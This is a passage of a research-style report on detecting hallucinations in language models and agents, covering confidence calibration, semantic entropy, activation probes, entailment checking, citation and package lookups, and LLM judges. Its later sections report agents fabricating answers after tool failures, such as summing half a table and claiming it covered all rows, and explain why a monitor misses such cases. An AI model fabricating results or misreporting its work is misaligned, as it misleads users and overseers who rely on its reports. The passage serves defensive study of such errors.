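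In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score (lower is better), 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Guessing randomly among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875. Five models did worse than this kind of guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367. These scores partly reflect accuracy, because answering more questions correctly can also lower the Brier score.

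The same confidence figure can correspond to different accuracy in different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested several models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, with an average confidence of 89%. An operator who set an alarm for confidence below 90% would therefore get very different results from each model.

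Sánchez also tested agents that had to find answers in a folder of financial documents. When the folder also contained irrelevant files, accuracy fell from 83–89% to 68–81%. Sánchez reports that the agents' stated confidence was the same for right and wrong answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a similar result on a task about the age of a text's author. For five of six leading models, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers.

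Other tasks give better results. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. They dropped 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. Its advance estimates separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.714, which is moderately good, especially as the model had already left out the problems it thought it was unlikely to solve.

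### What tuning does to confidence

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* cites research finding that supervised fine-tuning tends to keep a model's confidence calibrated, whereas tuning that maximises a reward leads to overconfidence. Supervised fine-tuning has the same kind of objective as pretraining, and that objective favours calibrated token probabilities. The finding fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that common grading schemes reward guessing.

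The effect of reasoning is less clear. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite evidence from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, that tuning models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. In their own test, however, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at the low reasoning setting to 0.117 at the standard one. Further reasoning did not help, as the score at the high setting was 0.121.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of the token probabilities in a single answer is a much better guide to whether the answer is right than the model's stated confidence.

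A model's activations may also contain a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one direction in the activations that tracked accuracy and another that tracked stated confidence. The two were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate reduced calibration error, but this requires access to the weights.

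### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

An operator without that access can ask the same question several times. If the model is guessing, its answers will often differ. Simply comparing the wording doesn't work, because "2019" and "It was issued in 2019" are the same answer. *Semantic entropy*, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024, compares meanings instead:

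1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, for example by having a language model judge whether each answer implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

Suppose the software asks ten times when Tomasz Zielinski received his safety auditor's certificate. Seven answers give 2019, two give 2018 and one gives 2021. The entropy is

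−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

The unit is the *nat* because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give 2.30 nats, and ten matching answers would give 0. The entropy depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. If the software mistakenly split the seven matching answers into groups of four and three because of their wording, the entropy would rise to 1.28 nats.

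A score of 0 means only that the answers agree. If the model gives 2019 all ten times and no certificate exists, semantic entropy will miss the fabrication. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as detecting a subset of hallucinations, which Farquhar and colleagues call "confabulations". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the same word for the opposite case, a wrong answer that recurs under every phrasing of the question. Rewording the question makes some other errors disappear, so sampling across several phrasings can expose more errors than repeating one prompt.

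In agents, one fabrication can also make the next look certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on long factual answers. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for those that started such a run. There were also almost four times as many of these follow-on claims. For instance, once the report mentions Zielinski's certificate, every sampled continuation may describe the same certificate. Asking about it in a new prompt without the earlier text may restore some of the variation.

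Chakrabarti also compared each model's token probabilities with those of a larger model. The smaller model's uncertainty halved within one token of the start of a fabrication, but its disagreement with the larger model took three to five tokens to halve. Comparison with a second model can therefore reveal a fabrication that the first model's uncertainty no longer shows.

### How well sampling works in later tests

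*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, with 16 detection methods tested on 17 datasets. Its main tests used five samples per question from each of four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the models for question answering (averaged over several datasets) and for tool calls.

| Method | What it uses | Question answering | Tool calls |
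|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One answer | 0.62–0.68 | 0.50–0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated samples and their probabilities | 0.59–0.66 | 0.60–0.63 (two models) |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between samples | Repeated samples | 0.63–0.74 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the tokens were on average | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.67–0.76 | 0.66–0.83 |
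| SAPLMA, a trained probe | Activations and labelled examples | 0.74–0.81 | 0.86–0.93 |

On question answering, semantic entropy did no better than stated confidence and did worse than perplexity, which needs no extra samples. Five samples give only a rough estimate of entropy, but SelfCheckGPT did better than semantic entropy with the same five. On summaries of news articles, which resemble an agent's reports more than quiz answers do, none of the 16 methods scored above 0.70.

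Semantic entropy can work well on short factual questions. On the trivia questions used in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), it reached an AUROC of 0.91 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.81 for Llama 3.3 70B. The entropy of the token probabilities did slightly better, at 0.94 and 0.84.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. At ten answers per claim, a report with 60 claims would need 600 extra answers, which the software would then have to group. A *semantic entropy probe* needs less compute because it estimates the entropy from the activations of a single answer. Obeso and colleagues describe such probes as somewhat less accurate than sampling, but in Li and colleagues' tests the probes beat sampling on question answering for three of the four models. An operator without access to activations could limit sampling to claims that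 trigger an action, such as a rejection.

### How a probe flags invented names and dates

Most sampling methods judge a whole answer, but a report can contain a real employer and an invented date in the same sentence. Obeso and colleagues trained probes to score every token as the model generates it:

1. The model writes long answers to thousands of prompts that call for names, dates and citations.
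2. A stronger model with web search marks each name, date or citation as supported or unsupported.
3. The researchers record the activations at every token, from a layer near the end of the network.
4. They train the probe to give high scores to tokens in unsupported items and low scores to the rest.

A linear probe calculates

score = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations for a token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. During use, the software applies this formula after each token, which adds almost no computation. A name or date gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because in "born in 2002" the error may lie only in the last two digits.

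On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Training small additions to the model's layers along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. At a false-positive rate of 10%, this version caught 72% of unsupported items, while semantic entropy caught 39%. The additions can change what the model writes, but in Llama 3.1 8B a penalty during training kept the change very small with little loss of detection accuracy.

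The probes also worked on new subjects. For the 70B model, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on medical answers and 0.86 on mathematics problems, although it was trained on neither test set. On long answers, probes trained only on short trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers. A probe for recruitment reports would therefore need to be trained on labelled reports, not just a public quiz dataset.

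A probe can also detect fabrications in text that a different model wrote, typically with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. A customer of a closed model could therefore run that model's output through an open model and apply a probe to the open model's activations. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests this method on answers based on source documents. The probe's F1 score was 0.76 overall but only about 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their answers.

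Obeso and colleagues do not consider their probes reliable enough for production. The labels are noisy, and a human reviewer agreed with 84% of a sample of 50. The method also targets invented items, so it may miss a false relationship between real ones, such as a claim that Zielinski worked for a real company that never employed him. When the researchers used the probe to stop doubtful answers to short questions, reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

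### Does a probe detect falsehood or unfamiliarity?

A high AUROC does not show what the probe detects. It might respond to falsehood itself, to the model's uncertainty, or to a superficial feature such as the length of the answer. It might also respond to unfamiliar subjects, since models make more errors about obscure people.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that probes mainly detect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu is drawing on a real and very common association between Obama and Chicago, whereas one that invents a birthplace for an unknown person has no such association.

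To separate these cases, the researchers blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the point where the model generates its answer. If this changed the predictions more than for the average correct answer, they classed the error as *associated*, and otherwise as *unassociated*. For Llama 3 8B, probes detected unassociated errors with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but associated errors with only 0.58 to 0.69. The probability of the answer's tokens gave an AUROC of 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones. Methods that compare repeated answers also had trouble with associated errors.

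The sorting rule may exaggerate this contrast because it selects associated errors for their internal resemblance to correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the information flow they blocked, but found the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the network. The distinction matters in practice because associated errors are more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

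The transfer between models can support either view. Obeso and colleagues interpret it as evidence of a general signal of factuality. But a probe on one model has no access to the uncertainty of another model that wrote the text, so it must be using its own model's response to the words. Their probes also did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller model had not learned some of the facts and so responded to true statements as if they were doubtful. That explanation would suggest that the probes detect unfamiliarity.

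*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove superficial cues. It added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to judge whether the added word was right. The word was right for half of the long answers and half of the short ones, so length alone could not help. The probes, trained only on trivia questions, had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new dataset and 0.57 to 0.68 on another. They beat ordinary probes in five of six comparisons.

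This is evidence of a signal that transfers between datasets, although the signal is weak in these models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. The design also does not completely rule out superficial cues. If correct answers tend to be short, a non-linear probe could learn to accept "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones. It could use the subject's familiarity in the same way.

Other work suggests that probes can pick up several signals at once. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that some directions in a model's activations track truth in general, while others track it only for one kind of statement. It cites research in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, and training on more than 40 datasets largely prevented this loss. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that how well a probe transfers also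 depends on the layer, the instructions and the difficulty of the task. This would explain why good results in one study may not be repeated in another.

### Checking tool calls before they run

A faulty tool call by the recruitment agent could write a score to the wrong applicant's record. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues at Amazon trained a classifier to catch such errors before the software executes the call (*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, 2026). The classifier covers calls to the wrong tool or to one that does not exist, bad or missing parameters, and results the model makes up without calling the tool.

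The classifier uses the final layer's activations at the tool's name, across the parameters and at the closing bracket. Healy and colleagues tested it on calculators for finance, health and similar tasks, and counted a call as wrong if it differed from a reference call. Its accuracy reached 86.4%, but most of the calls were correct, so a check that approved every call would also score well.

| Model | Accuracy of approving every call | Accuracy of the classifier | Wrong calls caught by the classifier | Wrong calls caught by resampling |
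|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 86% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 73% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen 7B | 83% | 74% | 62% | 45% |

For Qwen, the classifier was less accurate than approving every call, and only 34% of its alarms were correct. For GPT-OSS-20B, 86% of its alarms were correct, but it missed nearly half of the wrong calls. Resampling, which generated the call three times and compared the versions, was 94% to 95% accurate and raised almost no false alarms. The paper says that the classifier has higher recall than resampling, but it bases this on figures that average over correct and wrong calls. The resampling results for Llama and Qwen also imply a smaller share of wrong calls than the classifier results do, so the two methods are closely comparable only for GPT-OSS-20B.

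Resampling probably works well here because a calculation usually has one correct set of parameters. It may be less precise for web searches, where many queries are reasonable. In Li and colleagues' tests, the SAPLMA probe reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, which suggests that activations can reveal more than the Amazon classifier detected, at least when the training and test calls come from the same dataset.

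*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (Noël, 2026) uses attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. It treats tokens as points in a network, with attention as the strength of the links, and measures properties such as whether strongly linked tokens have similar activations. The method doesn't require training a classifier, but the operator needs 50 to 100 labelled calls to set the threshold.

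The headline result is a recall of 98.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The check caught 213 of the 217 wrong calls among 1,000. But roughly 690 of its 900 or so alarms were false, a precision of only 23.6%, and it flagged about 88% of the 783 sound calls. Flagging every call would have given a recall of 100% and a precision of 21.7%. The AUROC was 0.541, barely above chance. Noël calls a similar result for perplexity "illusory" in an appendix, and the same criticism applies here.

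Combining several measurements worked much better. For Mistral 7B v0.1, a combination of five reached an AUROC of 0.900, with 82.1% recall and 60.5% precision, or about 110 false alarms among 793 sound calls. Noël selected this combination from many layers and measures, so it may do less well on new calls. The third model, Qwen 2.5, had only half a billion parameters. All three models are small and old by late 2026 standards, and the results do not show whether the method works on the models that now run most agents.

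### Uncertainty is not falsehood

These checks mostly measure the model's uncertainty, which can be low for a false statement and high for a true one. If the agent has read a web page that wrongly names Zielinski as a site director, ten samples will probably agree and the entropy will be 0. A model may also recall a true fact about an obscure company with little confidence, and the check will flag it.

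An uncertainty score is therefore more useful for choosing which claims to look up than for deciding which are false. Suppose a batch of reports contains 600 names, dates and citations, 30 of them invented. If Obeso and colleagues' linear probe performed as it did on Llama 3.3 70B, catching about 65% of inventions at a false-positive rate of 10%, it would flag about 19 invented items and 57 correct ones. Reviewers would have to look up 76 items instead of 600, but they would miss 11 invented ones. If Cheang and colleagues are right, many of those 11 would be errors that the model produces in the same way as facts, and reviewers would need evidence from outside the model to find them.

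## Can claims be checked against documents and tool records?

An operator's logs normally contain the files an agent opened, the search results it received and the output of every tool. Software can compare the agent's claims with these records, usually in three steps:

1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. Search the records for the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. Decide whether those passages support the claim, contradict it or are silent on it.

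Suppose the recruitment report states that Tomasz Zielinski "managed 40 staff at the Leeds depot, left in 2022 and holds a safety auditor's certificate". His CV lists a job at the Leeds depot from 2017 to 2022, with 14 staff.

| Claim | Evidence in the CV | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Zielinski left the Leeds depot in 2022 | "2017–2022" | Supports |
| Zielinski managed 40 staff at the Leeds depot | "14 staff" | Contradicts |
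| Zielinski holds a safety auditor's certificate | None | Silent |

Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the software must replace "he" with "Zielinski". A verdict that the documents don't address a claim also depends on the search in step 2. If the search misses the page with the certificate, the check will flag a well-supported claim.

For step 3, many systems use an *entailment model*, a classifier trained on pairs of texts. It estimates the probability that the first text supports the second, contradicts it or does neither.

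### Why split the answer?

An entailment model that checks a whole answer at once can miss one false detail among many correct ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) notes that strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction of the third.

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) tests a checker called HallDetect on summaries of news articles. A small language model splits the summary into claims. HallDetect then divides the article into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces, which gives 31 passages of different lengths, because the evidence may be in one sentence or spread over several paragraphs. A claim's score is the highest probability of support from any passage minus the highest probability of contradiction from any passage.

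HallDetect combines the scores s₁ to sₙ of the n claims into

1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

and raises an alarm above 0.5. If any score is zero or negative, the result is 1. With scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.01, the result is about 0.80, so the one unsupported claim triggers an alarm. A simple average of the three scores would give 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 and no alarm.

When the entailment model compared the whole summary with the whole article, its recall was 52% and its precision 83%. HallDetect's recall was 96% to 100%, but its precision was 58% to 64%. On summaries of dialogues, about four in five of its alarms were false. HallDetect split both the summary and the article, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain in recall came from splitting the summary.

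Splitting a claim into parts can also make a check worse. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score by about 0.06 on one dataset when each part had its own evidence. When all the parts shared the evidence for the whole claim, the gain disappeared, and on another dataset the score fell by about 0.07.

HallDetect flags the whole answer, which would also work poorly for a long report. If a check had a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each sound claim, independently of the others, it would flag about 70% of error-free reports with 60 claims. A list of the flagged claims would be more useful to a reviewer than a verdict on the whole report.

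### A supported claim can still be false

An entailment model compares a claim only with the material the agent received, so it will not detect an error the agent copied from a web page. Oukelmoun and colleagues warn that a claim can be consistent with its source and still be false.

Old sources cause a similar problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its checker sometimes accepted outdated or ambiguous evidence. For example, a 2019 staff page may support the claim that an applicant holds a certificate, even though the certificate has since expired. To check whether the claim is still true, the operator would need an up-to-date source, such as the issuer's register.

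### HaluGate, a checker for live answers

vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, published in December 2025, describes a checker called HaluGate. (vLLM is open-source software for running language models.) In its main example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. A tool returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate works in four steps:

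1. A classifier reads the user's prompt and decides whether the answer needs a fact check. Poems, opinions and help with code skip the remaining steps.
2. The software collects the question, the answer and the tool results.
3. A detector labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported, and joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into spans. Here the spans are "1950" and "500 meters".
4. An entailment model compares each span with the tool results. It discards the flag if the results support the span, and otherwise rates a contradiction as more severe than silence.

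The operator decides whether HaluGate blocks a flagged answer, adds a warning or only logs it. If a factual question has no tool results to check the answer against, HaluGate can mark the answer as unverified.

According to vLLM, the full check typically takes 76 milliseconds, and 162 in slow cases. On longer inputs, the detector alone takes about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of source text and 365 for 16,000. A folder of 60 CVs could easily exceed 16,000 tokens.

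The detector's F1 score is only 0.59. vLLM reports that it misses nearly half of the unsupported text and that a third of its flags are false. The entailment model can remove false flags but can't recover anything the detector missed. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the complete pipeline. The first classifier was right on 96.4% of its validation examples, but it was trained mainly on questions, creative writing and code. It might treat "Score these applicants" as a request for an opinion, and HaluGate would then not check any claim in the report.

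### Tests on tool output and code

The best available outside evidence comes from the team behind LettuceDetect, the detector that inspired HaluGate's. They did not test HaluGate itself. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, took correct answers based on documents, tool output or code and changed small details, such as a version number or the name of a function. They then measured how well detectors found the changed text. These are the F1 scores, based on the overlap in characters between the flagged text and the changed text:

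| Source of the evidence | New LettuceDetect model | gpt-oss-120b, a general language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Tool output | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Code | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The new detector had an advantage because the errors in its training data were made the same way as those in the test. The older LettuceDetect, which was trained on ordinary documents, scored 0.17 on code.

Several widely used checkers also did badly on code, where about half of the answers contained an error. MiniCheck-7B had 100% recall and 50% precision, so it flagged nearly every answer. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 caught 90% of the faulty answers, but its 53% precision implies it also flagged about four in five sound ones. In most cases, the checkers treated correct new code as unsupported because it did not appear in the existing files. An operator should therefore test a checker on the agent's actual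 tools before letting it block anything.

Detectors do better on the kind of retrieved text most of them were designed for. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), human annotators had marked errors in 80.8% of the answers the detector flagged, but the detector missed 203 other answers with marked errors.

### Looking up papers and court cases

Software can check whether a cited paper exists by extracting the title, authors and year from the reference and searching for them in a database. In one of the largest tests of this approach, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) checked 69,557 citations produced without search tools by ten small and mid-sized models. Naser searched three databases and scored each match from 0 to 100, weighting the title at 60%, the authors at 20% and the year at 20%.

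Naser counted a citation as real if it scored at least 80. By this standard, the models' fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are probably much too high. Naser had another model search the web for 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. If all citations in that range count as real, the rates fall to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the overall rate falls from 42% to 17%. Of 75 citations that the lookup had rejected outright, 8 were also real.

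A runtime check with a strict threshold would therefore reject many references to real papers because of a mistake in the title or authors. The agent should correct the mistake instead of deleting the source.

Comparing author names is particularly useful because invented references often have plausible titles. The checker in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fabricated references in papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, mostly because the authors did not match. The test included no genuine references, so it doesn't measure how often the checker wrongly flags real ones. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) evaluated five other tools and found that their performance was limited by errors in extracting references, gaps in the databases and inconsistent results. *CiteAudit* (2026) provides a benchmark with human-checked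 labels that could make such tools easier to compare.

Checkers also need to compare several details of a court case. An anonymised name such as *R v J* can match more than one real case, so searching for the name alone might not have exposed the prosecutor's false citation. Even when every detail matches, the paper or judgment may not support the claim, so the checker has to obtain the text and compare it with the claim, as in the Zielinski example.

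### When several models name the same paper

Naser also tested whether agreement between models could replace a lookup. Of the titles that only one model named, 16.5% matched a real paper, compared with 87.4% of those named by two models and 95.6% of those named by three or more. Repeating the question to one model also helped. Of the titles that appeared in only one of three runs, 28.6% matched a real paper, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice. Naser argues that real papers leave a stable trace in the training data of many models, while invented titles vary from one random draw to the next.

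Keeping only titles that at least three models name also discards real papers, because it drops every title named by one or two models. Of the titles that only one model named, 16.5% matched a real paper, and most of those named by exactly two models were real. The match rates probably understate the loss, because a real paper with a misspelled title may count as a separate, unmatched title.

The discarded papers are likely to be less famous. The real papers the models cited had median citation counts of roughly 360 to 1,130, compared with 50 to 100 in their fields. An agent that used this filter for a literature review could miss most of the specialist work.

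The 95.6% figure may also be too high. Some of Naser's prompts gave the models a list of papers to choose from. If the agreement figures include those prompts, several models may have named the same real paper because it was on the list.

Agreement between models is even weaker evidence that a software package exists. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found 104 package names that all five tested models invented.

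### Looking up software packages

Churilov collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named in the answers did not exist at the time. Churilov queried the official Python and JavaScript registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all four queries failed to find it.

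Earlier versions of the study used out-of-date lists and counted some correct code as errors. For example, programmers install the Python package "opencv-python" but import it as "cv2", so searching the registry for "cv2" can raise a false alarm. Correcting these and similar problems lowered each model's rate by about a fifth.

A package that exists may still be dangerous, because an attacker can register a malicious package under a name that models tend to invent. A lookup will then find the package and let it through. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

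*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) adds a second check that examines a package's details, mainly how many people maintain it and whether it links to a GitHub repository. Half of the 179 names flagged as suspicious in its test already existed in the Python registry, so a lookup alone would have passed them. However, 36 of those flags were for "pil", which is also the import name of the well-known package Pillow. The flag was a false alarm if the model had written "import PIL", which is correct code, but useful if it had written "pip install pil", which would fetch a different package. For an agent that installs software, the check should therefore examine the exact install command before the agent runs it.

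### Can another model find the faulty step?

A lookup can't show that an agent made a bad plan or called the wrong tool. An operator can instead give the record of the whole run to another language model and ask it to find the first error. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 models as judges in this way. They took records of real agent runs and altered one turn to add one of three kinds of error:

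- In a planning error, the agent relies on an invented premise. For example, it might assume that the job requires a degree.
- In a tool-use error, it calls a tool with wrong or invented details, such as another applicant's name.
- In a perception error, it misreads a correct result, such as reporting 14 staff as 40.

The researchers then adjusted the later turns to fit the error. Half the runs in the test set were altered, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. The best judge reached 72.4% in English (GPT-5.4) and 64.6% in Chinese (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Two judges scored exactly 50% in Chinese, the same score they would get by giving every run the same verdict.

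Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at finding the faulty turn in English, with a score of 76.2%. That score counts only altered runs that the judge had already flagged correctly, so a judge that flagged 80% of faulty runs and found the right turn in 76% of those would locate the error in only 61% of all faulty runs. Planning errors were the hardest to detect and to locate. On average, the judges flagged 73% of runs with planning errors, compared with 82% for tool-use errors and 84% for perception errors.

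The artificial errors limit how far these results apply. People who inspected samples judged 92% of the English alterations and 84% of the Chinese ones valid, so even a perfect judge might not score 100%. Qiu and colleagues also tested the judges on naturally occurring agent errors. Across models, recall on the artificial and natural sets was strongly correlated (0.87), but accuracy was not (0.17). The benchmark may therefore help identify judges that catch many errors, but it is a poor guide to which would be most accurate in practice.

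### What agents do when a tool fails

Tools can also cause the problem. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases, a local web server and a command line. In each run, they made one chosen tool call fail in one of nine ways, such as cutting off part of the data or refusing access. They designed every task so that the agent could still reach the answer by another route.

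Claude Opus 5.5 compared the final answers from 2,100 such runs with the known correct answers. It classed answers that stated a wrong or unsupported value as fabricated, and answers that reported the data as unavailable or gave no result as honest failures.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
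| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. An operator who compared only their success rates would miss this difference.

The type of failure mattered too. These are results for five of the nine types, averaged across the agents:

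| Failure | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In one example of partial data, a tool returned only half of a table's rows. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars "across all rows", when the correct figure was 48,750 dollars. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated an answer in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

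The 38.3% rate probably understates the problem. In 101 of the 324 runs, the planned failure never took effect, either because the agent didn't make the relevant call or because the call's result could not be cut. If all the fabrications occurred in the other 223 runs, the rate there would be about 56%.

The agents rarely recovered from a denied permission partly because the experiment stopped them from changing file permissions. Without that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these runs rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Many operators would still want to keep the restriction.

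### Why partial data leads to fabrication

A permission error comes with a message that an agent can hardly mistake for data, but half a table can look complete. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where the agent doesn't notice that data are faulty and bases its answer on them. In 554 of 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

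Agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call at least three times, compared with 20.7% when they retried at most once. This doesn't fit well with another possible explanation, that agents invent answers after many failed attempts. But the comparison is weak evidence for silent ingestion, because the group that retried at most once includes the runs with partial data, where no visible failure prompted a retry.

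A more direct experiment changed only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable. All four agents fabricated more often with partial data than with the message, although the difference was small for Llama 3.1 8B (37% against 33%). This is good evidence that plausible but incomplete data cause many of the fabrications.

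Writing out its reasoning seems to give an agent a chance to notice that data is missing. When agents had to act without doing so, fabrication after partial data rose from 38% to 52%.

### A four-stage check on the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. After the first visible error, the monitor reviewed each step and could send the agent a correction. It also checked the final answer in four stages:

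1. *Grounding:* code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. *Restatement:* if the answer contains no value to check, the software tells the agent to restate its result and then checks again.
3. *Recalculation:* if the task calls for a sum, average or count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that differs.
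4. *Drift:* a language model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

The recalculation runs before the grounding stage can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output. After a rejection, the agent receives an instruction and may revise its answer once.

The researchers chose code for the first three stages because an earlier monitor, which had a language model judge whether the answer was fabricated, worked badly. Its 118 rejections included 39 correct answers and 46 wrong ones.

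The grounding stage can also miss fabrications, because it rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in the records. A report with Zielinski's real employment dates and an invented certificate would pass. Reports with many facts would need each claim checked against the records.

The table compares the monitor with simpler changes to the agent:

| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated after partial data |
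|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| Code-only monitor (no drift stage) | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Instruction to report missing data | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |

The full monitor lowered fabrication for all four agents and produced more correct answers for three of them. For the fourth, Claude Haiku 4.5, fabrication fell by 6.9 percentage points, but correct answers fell by 5.7. Some of the gain may come from a stronger model's advice during the run rather than from the final check. That advice took an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the final check added at most one.

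A short instruction to report missing data and never invent a value reduced fabrication almost as much as the code-only monitor and added almost no overhead. The instruction did not increase the agents' correct answers, while the monitor raised them by about 9 points.

### Why answers built on truncated data pass the check

The full monitor reduced fabrication after partial data by only 6 points, and the code-only version did not reduce it at all. In 224 of the 324 runs with this type of failure, the full monitor never acted, because only a visible error triggered it and a truncated table doesn't produce one.

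The final check misses the same kind of error even when it runs. In the revenue example, the agent received incomplete records. The code would add up the rows in those records and get 32,000, which matches the answer. The drift stage would also pass it, because the agent answered the right question.

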